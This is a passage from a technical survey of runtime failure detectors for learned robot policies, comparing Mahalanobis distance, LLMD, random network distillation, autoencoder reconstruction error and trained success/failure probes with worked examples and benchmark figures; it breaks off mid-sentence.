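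Local distances don't have this problem. With 1,000 independent stored steps, the nearest one to a half-open gripper is typically about 0.35 away, while the nearest one to a typical open gripper is less than 0.001 away. Two k-means centroids would also work, since they would settle near $-1$ and $+1$. A time-varying threshold doesn't fix the single Gaussian here, because the half-open gripper scores lower than a normal one in either phase and the alarm only goes off when the score is too high.

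*VLA-FAIL* measures the effect of pooling, though across positions in the action chunk rather than phases of the task. On a real kitchen task, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.67 when one Gaussian was fitted to the feature vectors from all positions, and 1.00 when each position had its own. On a task with a mixer, using separate Gaussians raised the area from 0.74 to 0.98. Separate Gaussians probably help because actions further in the future are harder to predict and rely on different features.

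Those per-position Gaussians still pooled every phase of the kitchen task, which is long and has several stages. So the gripper example doesn't show that a single Gaussian always fails. In a space of a thousand dimensions, the phases may differ along a few directions, and a failing run can stand out along the many others.

### Too many features, too few rollouts

A covariance matrix for $d$ features has $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries, which comes to 18.9 million for the 6,144-dimensional embeddings of Podolinsky and colleagues. Their real-robot data contain 145 successful rollouts, and about 80 remain for fitting once one task and the test episodes are set aside.

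If there are no more stored embeddings than features, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. The stored data have zero variance in some directions, so the distance formula divides by zero. A good estimate needs far more data than an invertible one. With 2,000 independent Gaussian embeddings of 1,000 features, a new successful step has about twice the squared distance of a stored one, although both come from the same distribution. A threshold set on the stored data would therefore raise far too many alarms, so calibration needs rollouts that weren't used in the fit.

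Steps within a rollout are also far from independent, since the scene barely changes from one step to the next. Suppose a rollout has 150 steps, and the correlation of a feature between neighbouring steps is 0.95 and decays geometrically from there. For estimating a variance, those 150 steps are equivalent to about eight independent ones. A hundred such rollouts contain 15,000 steps but are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, which is fewer than the 1,024 features at each position in π0's action expert. For the k-NN distance, all $k$ neighbours may come from the same rollout, so averaging over them adds little. Splitting the data by step instead of by rollout also leaves a near-copy of every held-out step among the stored features.

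The usual remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\bar v\, I,$$

where $\bar v$ is the average variance of the features. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the variances in the two-feature example change from 4 and 0.25 to 3.63 and 0.63, and the distances of the two points from 1 and 4 to 1.05 and 2.53. At $\lambda = 1$ both points have the same distance again, as in the Euclidean case. Shrinkage thus trades sensitivity in the low-variance directions for protection against variances that only look small because there was too little data.

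*VLA-FAIL* instead adds a small constant to the diagonal, $\Sigma + 10^{-6} I$, and recommends leaving it untuned because it serves only to keep the matrix invertible. This is reasonable when there is plenty of data, but with too little data, a deviation of 0.01 in a direction where the stored features never varied adds 100 to the squared distance.

Even with a perfect covariance, the distance can obscure a change in one feature because it adds up contributions from every feature. For Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal step with 1,024 features averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 45. A failure that moves a single feature by five standard deviations adds only about 25, which is well within the normal variation. A detector that monitored only that feature would catch the failure easily, but the feature can't be identified from success-only data.

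### From image classifiers to LLMD

Distance scores on network features come from image classification. Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained classifier, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scored a new image by its distance to the nearest class mean. Sun and colleagues (2022) dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scaled all feature vectors to the same length and used the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image.

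A robot policy has no classes by which to group its states. If it uses diffusion or flow matching, its later features also depend on the random noise it starts from when generating an action. *VLA-FAIL* adapts the Mahalanobis distance to these conditions in a score called last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD).

LLMD reads the features just before the final linear layer of the action head. To isolate the effect of the observation, the detector draws one noise vector $a_0^*$ at the outset and uses it for every observation $o$, always at flow time 0:

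$$f^*(o) = f(o,\ \tau = 0,\ a_0^*).$$

At flow time 0, the action head normally receives pure noise whatever the scene, so the same noise vector is a normal input for every observation. At later times, it receives a partly denoised action that should already fit the scene, so a fixed vector would itself be an unfamiliar input.

After the VLA has been finetuned on a task's demonstrations, a single pass over those demonstrations gives a mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$ for each position $s$ in the action chunk. At runtime, the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over the positions:

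$$\max_s\ (f^*(o)_s - \mu_s)^\top (\Sigma_s + \lambda I)^{-1} (f^*(o)_s - \mu_s).$$

There is a theoretical reason to expect this distance to track unreliable actions. *VLA-FAIL* notes that it is closely related to the last-layer Laplace approximation, a method that treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain. For a linear layer the calculation is short. If $\phi$ is the new feature vector and the rows of $\Phi$ are those of the training data, uncertainty about the weights gives the output a variance proportional to

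$$\phi^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I)^{-1}\phi.$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, apart from the centring of the features and a factor for the number of examples. A large value means that the training data did little to constrain the weights in the direction of the new features, so the action is partly a guess. The argument applies only to the final layer. If an earlier layer encodes the scene incorrectly and produces features similar to those from training, the distance stays small.

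*VLA-FAIL* tested LLMD with π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, on six real-robot tasks with about 80 rollouts each. LLMD's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. These figures overstate LLMD's performance because random guessing already gives an area equal to the share of rollouts that failed, and on some tasks most rollouts failed.

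Comparing the methods on identical features is more informative. RND averaged 0.92 and 0.73 for the two policies, and logpZO averaged 0.90 and 0.76. On a second measure, which combines precision with how early the alarm comes, LLMD, RND and logpZO were also close, within 0.02 of each other. LLMD took 70 minutes to prepare, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO, because RND and logpZO require training networks. Most of the RND and logpZO results come from a single run, so small differences mean little, but these results provide no evidence that a learned density improves on a Gaussian.

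The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of score. RND's area fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when it used π0.5's features from all flow times with fresh random noise instead of LLMD's fixed-noise features.

Fixing the noise can make the result depend on which noise vector was drawn. On the kitchen task with π0.5, LLMD's area over three draws had a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82. On most other tasks, the interval was only a few hundredths wide.

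The threshold was a bigger problem. *VLA-FAIL* calibrates on 20 successful rollouts for a false-alarm rate of 5%. With so few rollouts, the standard conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one outlier can make it too high for the detector to work. With X-VLA, LLMD detected every failure on the kitchen task but only 7% on a task with blocks. Its area under the precision-recall curve on the blocks task was 0.83, so the score ranked the rollouts fairly well, but the threshold was too high.

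LLMD did best when the policy retried the same action endlessly or fell back on default movements unrelated to the scene. It can miss failures in which the features stay close to those from the demonstrations, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores the instruction. It also needs the finetuning data, so a team that has only the finished policy can't use it.

LLMD scores each step separately, without smoothing. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that adds up Mahalanobis distances over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. The distances are computed on the policy's embeddings of point clouds (3D scans of the scene). Mahalanobis distance was the most stable of the distances tried. A single noisy step has little effect on the total, while small, persistent deviations accumulate. But the total can only grow,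 so the score partly reflects elapsed time, and a slow success scores higher than a quick one.

### Subtracting the distance to failures

"Mahalanobis" and "k-NN" also appear as baselines in *SAFE* and in the tests of Podolinsky and colleagues, but there the names refer to something else. Those baselines store embeddings from failed rollouts as well, and the score is

$$s(x) = D_{\text{succ}}(x) - D_{\text{fail}}(x),$$

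the distance to the successes minus the distance to the failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a paper on monitoring VLAs, does the same and says plainly that it extends the standard methods with failure data.

With Gaussians and squared distances, the subtraction has a clear meaning:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(x)}{p_{\text{success}}(x)} = \tfrac12\left(D_{\text{succ}}^2(x) - D_{\text{fail}}^2(x)\right) + \text{constant}.$$

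This is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the numerator estimated from examples. The score is therefore a simple classifier and no longer measures novelty. Suppose successes are centred at 0 on some feature and known failures at 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A state at 4 scores $4 - 0 = 4$. A state at $-4$ is just as far from the successes, but it scores $4 - 8 = -4$, the same as a typical success at 0. The detector will therefore rate a new kind of failure on that side as safe.

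Podolinsky and colleagues used failed rollouts to select their distance baselines as well as to fit them. They tried 26 configurations and kept the ones that did best on validation episodes. The results for these baselines therefore depend on labelled failure data and can't show whether successful rollouts alone are enough to predict failure.

Distance scores also depend on new failures resembling old ones. In all six settings that Podolinsky and colleagues tested, the early-detection area of the Mahalanobis baseline fell by more than half from seen to unseen tasks. An embedding from an unfamiliar task may be far from both the stored successes and the stored failures, and the difference between two large distances is then a poor indicator of whether the robot is failing.

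### Memory and latency

Podolinsky and colleagues measured the costs of the two-sided versions on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. The last row shows their own trained probe, VLA-TuG.

| Detector | Fitting time | Memory | Time per step, GPU | Time per step, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 15.2 s | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.37 ms |
| k-NN (Euclidean) | 0.4 s | 3,056 MB | 13.19 ms | 368.83 ms |
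| PCA-k-means | 39.9 s | 1.6 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.055 ms |
| VLA-TuG probe | 6.8 s | 26.5 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.94 ms |

The 302 MB are two matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 numbers at four bytes each, one for successes and one for failures. A success-only version would need half as much memory, and more data wouldn't increase that amount. The k-NN detector stores an embedding for every training step, and at four bytes per number its 3,056 MB correspond to about 124,000 embeddings. It compares each new step with all of them, so its memory and latency grow with every added rollout.

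In these tests, each policy call took 54 ms, and the robot took 400 ms to carry out eight actions per call. On a GPU, k-NN increases the call time by about a quarter and still finishes within the 400 ms. On a CPU, it takes nearly the whole 400 ms. Mahalanobis distance is fast enough on either.

LLMD also adds little delay, because its forward pass can run in parallel with the sampling of the action. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, *VLA-FAIL* measured an increase from 136 to 139 ms per call for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5, with at most 0.4% more memory. These figures include the check on overlapping action chunks that runs alongside LLMD. If the policy doesn't need varied actions, it can also start its own sampling from the fixed noise vector, so that its normal computation produces the features LLMD needs.

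## Random network distillation and reconstruction error

A success-only detector can work without estimating a density or storing past embeddings. Instead, an engineer trains a network on a task using only familiar data, and the detector uses the network's error on each new input as a novelty score. Almost any task works, as long as the detector can compute the correct answer for every input. In random network distillation (RND), the network learns to copy the outputs of a random function, while an autoencoder learns to reproduce its input.

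### RND as a reward for exploration

RND comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, so an agent that acts at random rarely finds one. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (*Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018) therefore gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

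An older bonus of this kind was the error of a network that predicts the next observation. It breaks down when the future is random. An agent facing a television that shows static can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning the bonus and stays where it is. Burda and colleagues chose a prediction task whose answer depends only on the current observation. A target network $g$ with random, frozen weights turns each observation $x$ into a vector. A predictor network $f_\theta$ learns to output the same vector for the observations the agent has collected, by minimising

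$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(x) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The target defines the correct output for every input, and the predictor learns to match it only where it has data. Using this bonus without the game's reward, the agent found more than half of the rooms. When trained with both the bonus and the game's reward, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the target, a predictor that lacks the information or capacity to match the target, and training that fails to find the best weights. Only the first indicates that an input is novel. Random network distillation removes the second by using a deterministic target and the third by using a predictor at least as expressive as the target, but imperfect training can still cause error.

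A predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible input, and then nothing would look novel. To see whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of images of one other digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as its number in the training set rose, so the predictor hadn't learned to copy the target everywhere. This result is about average errors, but a detector with a threshold needs most individual unfamiliar inputs to score above nearly all familiar ones.

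They also mention that even predicting zero for every input can produce a usable bonus. This makes it more plausible that the one-step version of logpZO, in which a network learns to return its input with the sign flipped, works as a novelty score without estimating density.

An exploring agent keeps training its predictor, so the bonus for a state shrinks with repeated visits. A failure detector trains the predictor once, on successful data, and then freezes it like the target network. ReDiffuser, by He and colleagues, uses RND to pick the most reliable of several decisions sampled from a diffusion model. FAIL-Detect adapted its RND score from ReDiffuser.

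### A linear example

Suppose inputs have two features and the target is linear with weights (1, 2), so $g(x) = x_1 + 2x_2$. The predictor is also linear, starts with weights (0, 0), and trains only on points of the form $(a, 0)$. At such a point, the gradient of the squared error is

$$2(\theta_1 - 1)\,a\cdot(a, 0).$$

Its second component is always zero. Training therefore moves $\theta_1$ to 1 and never changes $\theta_2$, and the predictor ends up with weights (1, 0). The score of a new point, taken as the unsquared error, is

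$$|g(x) - f_\theta(x)| = 2|x_2|.$$

The points (5, 0) and (5000, 0) both score 0, even if every training point had $a$ between $-1$ and 1. The point (0, 1) scores 2, although it is much closer to the training data. Linear RND therefore detects new directions but not distance along a direction already present in the training data.

The score also depends on the random draw of the target's weights. If the second weight had been 0.01, the point (0, 1) would have scored 0.01 and probably been judged familiar. Practical versions of RND therefore use targets with many outputs, which are unlikely to all be insensitive to the same direction. Burda and colleagues relate this to ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several trained networks. Each output acts as one ensemble member but requires much less computation than a separate network.

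The scale of the features matters for the same reason. If $x_2$ is a gripper opening in metres, a change from 0 to 0.08 adds only 0.16 to the score, and a frozen target can't learn to compensate. Burda and colleagues subtract each feature's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and clip the result to between $-5$ and 5. Clipping prevents a failure detector from distinguishing a feature 50 standard deviations from its mean from one at five.

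So far the predictor has trained until its error on familiar data is zero. If training stops earlier, the score also reflects how much each feature varied. Take the two features from the Mahalanobis example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the same target and starting weights as before. With a small learning rate, the remaining weight errors after training time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) are

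$$e^{-8t} \quad\text{and}\quad 2e^{-0.5t}.$$

At $t = 1$, the point (2, 0) scores 0.0007 and the point (0, 2) scores 2.4. Mahalanobis distance ranks them in the same order. By $t = 10$, the score of (0, 2) has fallen to 0.03, and with unlimited training it goes to zero. The number of training epochs therefore matters in RND, and a team with no failed rollouts has little to tune it on.

### What nonlinearity changes

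A nonlinear target can bend outside the training data, and a predictor that has never seen data there has no reason to bend in the same way. Consider a target with a single input,

$$g(x) = x + 2\max(0,\, x - 3),$$

whose slope changes from 1 to 3 at $x = 3$. If all training data lie between $-1$ and 1, a predictor that simply continues its straight line will output $x$ everywhere. At $x = 5$ the error is 4, and from there it grows by 2 for each unit of distance. So a nonlinear network can detect distance along a familiar direction. At $x = 2.5$, however, the error is still zero, although the point is well outside the training range.

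Real networks have thousands of such bends, spread over many directions, so large blind spots are less likely. But where the bends lie and how fast the error grows beyond them depend on the random weights, the activation function and the number of layers. If the activation function levels off for large inputs, the error levels off too. Xu and colleagues warn that detectors of this type can be sensitive to the design of the network. They don't report an experiment that varies the design, though they used a larger RND network on their real robots to improve performance.

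### Two versions for robot policies

Xu and colleagues and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* both apply RND to features from the policy's encoder. The second paper calls its detector FIPER and its RND score RND-OE, for "observation embedding". FIPER raises an alarm only when RND-OE and a measure of uncertainty in the policy's actions both cross their thresholds. The two versions of RND differ in most other respects:

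| | RND in FAIL-Detect | RND-OE in FIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Input | encoder features, robot state and predicted action chunk | observation embedding |
| Training data | the policy's training demonstrations | 10 or 50 successful rollouts of the policy |
| Networks | same design as the policy network | fully connected, 4 layers (target) and 6 layers (predictor) |
| Training | 200 epochs in simulation, 2,000 on hardware | 250 epochs |
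| Score | squared error at the current step | unsquared error, summed over recent policy calls |

Including the action allows the detector in FAIL-Detect to detect an unusual combination of a familiar scene and a familiar action. Suppose one number describes how far the object is to the right of the gripper, and demonstrators always move by that amount. Each training pair of observation and action then has the form $(a, a)$. With target weights (1, 2), a linear predictor that starts at zero learns the weights (1.5, 1.5), which match the target's output on every such pair. The pair (1, −1), a move away from the object, scores 1, although both numbers are ordinary by themselves. A score computed from the observation alone would miss this. However, a diffusion or flow-matching policy samples its actions, so a score that includes the action can vary between calls even when the scene doesn't change.

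RND-OE leaves the action out and places the policy's frozen encoder $h$ inside both networks:

$$s(O_t) = \|f_\theta(h(O_t)) - g(h(O_t))\|.$$

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives two reasons for reusing the encoder. The encoder was trained together with the policy, so it should filter out visual details that don't affect the policy's actions, whereas a detector that works on raw images may raise alarms over visual noise. The detector also doesn't have to learn to process images, so a few rollouts are enough to train it. RND on raw images performed "significantly worse" in the FIPER experiments, but the paper gives no figures. RND-OE can't distinguish an unfamiliar scene from a familiar one if the frozen encoder maps both to the same embedding.

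The predictor has more layers than the target so that it can match the target closely on familiar data. It has more than 21 million weights, and some of the training sets are tiny. In a task where a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table, ten rollouts averaging about eight policy calls each provide roughly 80 embeddings of 96 features, too few to span all 96 dimensions. In the linear case, a new successful run would almost certainly have a component in a direction absent from the training data, and that alone would give it a higher score than the training runs.

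### Summing over a window

FIPER adds up the scores from the last $w$ policy calls. The reasoning is that current policies often recover after briefly encountering an unfamiliar state, but several unfamiliar observations in a row are likely to cause compounding errors. Suppose the score is normally 1. In one rollout it jumps to 4 for a single call, and in another it stays at 2 for five calls. A detector that uses only one call's score at a time ranks the first rollout as more suspicious. With $w = 5$, the sums are 8 and 10, so the second rollout ranks higher. If the scores were squared before summing, both sums would be 20.

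A window also delays the alarm, because the sum has fewer than $w$ terms at the start of a rollout and a constant threshold is harder to reach then. A long window can cover the whole rollout. In the experiments, the combined detector worked best with windows of 25 calls for one of its scores and 50 for the other. No chair-pushing rollout lasted longer than 22 calls, so on that task both sums were running totals, which partly reflect elapsed time.

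### RND-OE on its own

FIPER also tested RND-OE as a separate detector, on three simulated and two real tasks. It used the window and threshold type that gave the best average result across tasks, on a measure that rewards both accuracy and early alarms. For RND-OE, the best window was a single call. A longer window may still help the combined detector, but these results don't show that it helps RND-OE alone.

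Averaged over the five tasks, RND-OE detected 89% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 55%, while logpZO detected 55% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 16%. Their balanced accuracies were 67% and 69%, so the two scores separate failures from successes about equally well, but RND-OE raises alarms much more often. Its alarms also came earlier, on average at 18% of the maximum rollout length, compared with 35% for logpZO.

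In PushT, a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, RND-OE raised its correct alarms on average 2% of the way through a rollout, before the second policy call. At that point the robot has barely moved, so the detector is mostly reacting to the starting scene. It also raised an alarm in 69% of the successful PushT rollouts.

The thresholds were supposed to keep false alarms between 1% and 10%, but that guarantee doesn't apply when objects or starting positions are altered, as they were in most of the test rollouts. FIPER also trains the predictor and sets the threshold on the same successful rollouts, so the threshold will tend to be too low for new ones. The paper suggests that using separate sets might reduce this problem, but with only ten successful rollouts from a real robot, splitting them leaves very few for either purpose.

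RND-OE's results also varied more across training runs than logpZO's. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation of its false-alarm rate was 14 percentage points on a block-stacking task and 30 on the chair task, compared with less than 1 and 3 for logpZO. The random target may cause part of this variation, as in the linear example. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent in reinforcement learning by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution. The method assumes that these distributions are independent for different states, which the paper acknowledges may not hold for similar states. It is an open question whether the method would make a failure detector more stable.

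### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder's encoder compresses the input into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the input from that code. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt input. Because the code has fewer numbers than the input, the network has to rely on regularities in the training data. An unfamiliar input may lack those regularities, in which case the network should reconstruct it poorly.

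In the earlier example with training points $(a, 0)$, a linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the first feature and discards the second. It rebuilds $(x_1, x_2)$ as $(x_1, 0)$, so its unsquared error is $|x_2|$. This error equals the linear RND score without the random weight of 2, and it also fails to flag $(5, 0)$, where it is zero.

In 1993, Dean Pomerleau proposed input reconstruction as a measure of reliability for networks that guide mobile robots. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, applied it to a robot that navigates with a deep network. When an autoencoder indicates that the input is novel, the robot switches from the network to a cautious fallback behaviour. In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than with the fallback alone. In new ones, it could collect training data safely, so that they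 became familiar over time. A false alarm here only slows the robot down, whereas in a manipulation task it may end the attempt.

### Reconstruction error in a simulated kitchen

*Error-Aware Imitation Learning from Teleoperation Data for Mobile Manipulation* (Wong, Tung et al., 2021) applies reconstruction error to robots that both drive and manipulate objects. In the paper's simulation, a one-armed robot carries a bowl between a table, a sink, a dresser and a dishwasher. The detector is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. Training adds a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a standard Gaussian.

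Wong and colleagues describe their VAE as predicting a future goal state from the current state. People may pursue the same goal in several ways, so this prediction involves some of the randomness that RND avoids. Wong and colleagues account for this by giving the model a prior with several modes. The first time the error crosses a threshold, the arm moves to a default pose and the policy tries again. If the error stays high, or if further alarms follow, the detector ends the attempt.

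They tested the detector on 90 rollouts for each of five tasks. Because the simulation is repeatable, they could run each rollout again without the detector and check whether the policy would have failed. With demonstrations from an experienced operator, the detection rate and precision were both between 86% and 100%.

This precision was easier to reach because the policy failed often. In the task of moving the bowl from the dishwasher to the dresser, for example, the policy succeeded in 37% of rollouts. The detector caught every failure and had a precision of 86%, but its false-alarm rate works out to about 29%.

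When the demonstrations came from inexperienced operators, precision stayed at 90% or more, but the detection rate fell to between 44% and 95%. Wong and colleagues suggest that noisy demonstrations cover a wider range of states, so the VAE learns to reconstruct more of the states that occur in failures. High precision is easy to achieve when most rollouts fail. In one task the policy succeeded in only 1.1% of rollouts, so an alarm in every rollout would have had a precision of 98.9%, slightly better than the detector's 98.4%.

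The retry had little effect on success rates with expert demonstrations. Interventions did more harm after the experimenters swapped the furniture's positions and finetuned both the policy and the detector on a few new demonstrations. On the task of setting the table from the dishwasher, the success rate was 40% without the detector and 24% with it.

### Why novel inputs can reconstruct well

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, dispute the assumption behind all these monitors, that an autoencoder reconstructs normal data more accurately than anomalies. The linear autoencoder, for example, reconstructs the anomaly (5, 0) perfectly. But this point can still be detected from its code. If the training values of $a$ are spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, a code of 5 is almost nine standard deviations from the mean. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder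 Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) therefore supplements the reconstruction error with a Mahalanobis distance.

A flexible decoder creates further blind spots. With a one-number code and two features, the decoder's possible outputs form a curve in the plane. Training determines the curve only near familiar data, and elsewhere a flexible decoder can bend it in any direction. Novel points near the curve have a low error. A longer code turns the curve into a surface that covers more of the input space, and if the code is as long as the input, the network can copy everything. The problem is worse with images because unfamiliar objects consist of the same edges, corners and smooth surfaces as familiar ones. A decoder that has learned to draw these parts can often draw them in a new arrangement. A very short code prevents this but also blurs familiar images, which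 raises the scores of successful runs.

Even when the decoder gets something wrong, the pixel error may not reflect how much the mistake matters. Suppose a small nut covers 10 by 10 pixels of a 96-by-96 greyscale image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. If the decoder draws the nut in the gripper when it has fallen out, and each of those 100 pixels is off by 0.5, the mean squared error rises by 0.0027. If the lights get brighter and the decoder's image is off by 0.1 in every pixel, the error rises by 0.01, almost four times as much.

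One remedy is to look for novelty in what the policy uses, which is why FIPER works on embeddings instead of images. Chen, Yoon and Shao take a similar approach for systems such as self-driving cars in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*. They judge an image's novelty using what the prediction network has learned, so changes to parts of the scene that the network ignores should matter less.

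## Probes trained on labelled successes and failures

*SAFE* argues against using novelty detectors for generalist policies, and proposes training a probe on rollouts labelled as successes and failures instead. An unfamiliar embedding is a plausible warning sign for a robot that performs a single task, because such a robot mostly encounters familiar states. A generalist policy such as a VLA constantly receives new instructions, objects and scenes, and still often succeeds. A detector that raised an alarm at every new task would therefore give a false alarm whenever the policy succeeded at one.

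For a probe to work on new tasks, failures in different tasks must have something in common. They may well, because in most manipulation tasks the gripper can close on nothing, the arm can get stuck, or the movements can become erratic. If the policy represents an empty gripper in much the same way whether it should hold a mug or a marker, a probe that has learned to recognise the problem with mugs should also recognise it with markers. Similarly, classifiers trained on the internal features of language models can tell truthful answers from made-up ones.

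Labels also help when a failure changes only a few features and so barely affects the Mahalanobis distance. A probe trained on examples of that failure can weight those features heavily and ignore the others, including those that change whenever the task is new.

### Failure zones in the embeddings

The first evidence that failures on different tasks share a common mark in the policy's embeddings comes from plots in *SAFE*. The plots use t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional vectors in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. It doesn't use the success labels, so any separation in the plots comes from the embeddings. For π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, embeddings from failing rollouts of different tasks gather in one region, the "failure zone". In one rollout, the embeddings stay outside this region until the robot drops a pot, and then move into it. The embeddings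 of π0 show a similar pattern.

However, π0-FAST mostly fails on LIBERO because its actions become unstable and swing the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. The images and joint angles then look alike across tasks, so it is not surprising that failures from different tasks share a region of feature space. Failed LIBERO rollouts are also longer than successful ones, so if the plots include whole rollouts, most of the late steps come from failures.

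OpenVLA tends to freeze, and the embeddings from its failures form small clusters scattered across the plot instead of a single zone. For π0-FAST on a real Franka arm with 13 tasks, successes and failures did not visibly separate. *SAFE* attributes this to the greater diversity of these tasks, which means their failures have no single meaning.

A probe may be able to separate successes from failures even when they overlap in a t-SNE plot, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a difference along a few directions. On the real Franka robot, a probe reached a ROC-AUC of 87% on the tasks it was trained on and 64% on unseen tasks. The real-robot data thus give the weakest support for a failure signal shared across tasks, although they are closest to actual use.

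### Two small probes

*SAFE* tests two designs. SAFE-MLP passes each embedding $e_\tau$ through a two-layer network $g$, converts the output to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function $\sigma$, and adds up these numbers over the rollout:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau)).$$

With $y = 1$ for a failed rollout and $y = 0$ for a successful one, the loss for a rollout of $T$ steps is

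$$y\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t - s_t) + (1-y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t.$$

The score at step $t$ can't exceed $t$. Training pushes the scores of failed rollouts towards $t$ and those of successful rollouts towards zero.

SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates a memory vector at every step, so its output can depend on the order of events. Its score is $s_t = \sigma(\mathrm{LSTM}(e_{1:t}))$, and its loss is the cross-entropy, summed over all steps:

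$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[y\log s_t + (1-y)\log(1-s_t)\right].$$

The LSTM's score can fall when the robot recovers, while the MLP's running total can only grow. Both probes have 256 hidden units, which limits overfitting, and usually train in less than a minute. Weights in the loss make failures and successes count equally even when one is much more common.

### A five-step score by hand

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup, misses it at step 4, and carries on with an empty gripper. SAFE-MLP might produce these numbers:

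| Step $t$ | $g(e_t)$ | $\sigma(g(e_t))$ | Score $s_t$ | $t - s_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

If calibration on successful rollouts gives thresholds of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, the probe raises the alarm at step 4. An operator would want this result, but training would still penalise the probe heavily, with a loss of 11.0 for this failed rollout (the sum of the last column).

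The output at step 1 enters all five scores, while the output at step 5 enters only one. Grouping the same loss by step gives

$$5(0.9) + 4(0.9) + 3(0.8) + 2(0.2) + 1(0.1) = 11.0.$$

The first two steps account for 8.1 of this, or nearly three quarters. The largest penalties therefore fall on steps where the robot was still doing well. Cross-entropy weights all steps equally, but if the LSTM's scores were these same five outputs, the first two steps would still make up 70% of its loss.

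### The cost of one label per rollout

Labelling every step of a failed rollout as failure takes little work, since somebody only has to record whether the robot succeeded. Collecting the rollouts takes more work. In *SAFE*, the Franka data alone consist of 780 rollouts.

Labels taken from each rollout's final outcome contradict each other. If the robot reaches for the cup in the same way in every rollout, the reach is labelled "failure" in some rollouts and "success" in others. With the class weights, the LSTM minimizes its loss on the reach by outputting 0.5. The MLP's loss on the reach is then the same for any output, because the failed and successful rollouts push the output equally hard in opposite directions.

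This would do little harm with unlimited data, but the probes in *SAFE* train on only about 210 rollouts per policy on LIBERO, and their inputs have at least a thousand features. A probe can therefore separate the early steps of failed and successful rollouts using incidental details, such as the exact position of a bowl, that don't help predict failure on a new task.

*FailureSpot* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* both describe the labels on early steps as noise. That is right if the probe is meant to detect whether the robot is failing now. If it is meant to predict whether the rollout will eventually fail, the labels are correct, though the embedding may contain nothing that predicts the failure. Podolinsky and colleagues choose to predict eventual failure, and they discard the steps after the mistake rather than the early ones.

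### Four ways to label a failed rollout

Their probe, VLA-TuG, is an LSTM of the same size as SAFE-LSTM with several small output networks attached. Podolinsky and colleagues trained it with four labelling schemes, which differ only in how they treat failed rollouts. For a failed rollout of ten steps, with the onset at step 6 and a window of two steps before it, the labels would be:

| Scheme | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–6 | Steps 7–10 |
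|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | failure | failure | left out |
| Onset | success | failure | left out |
| Post-onset | success | failure | failure |
| Whole rollout (as in *SAFE*) | failure | failure | failure |

The window in their experiments is about 2.4 seconds. Pre-onset labels are meant to train the probe on the signs that precede a mistake, which an early alarm depends on, rather than on its aftermath, such as a bowl lying on the floor. In a long failed rollout, the steps after the mistake can outnumber those before it. On LIBERO-X, for example, the mistake comes after about 12 seconds on average, while rollouts that fail only by running out of time last 60 seconds. Pre-onset training leaves out the later steps because labelling them as successes would train the probe to score failed attempts as successes.

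The comparison uses the area under the curve of early detection rate against false-alarm rate, up to a false-alarm rate of 40% and scaled so that a perfect detector scores 100. Guessing does not score zero. A detector that raised its alarm at the first step of randomly chosen rollouts would have equal early-detection and false-alarm rates, which gives an area of 20. On unseen tasks, the areas were:

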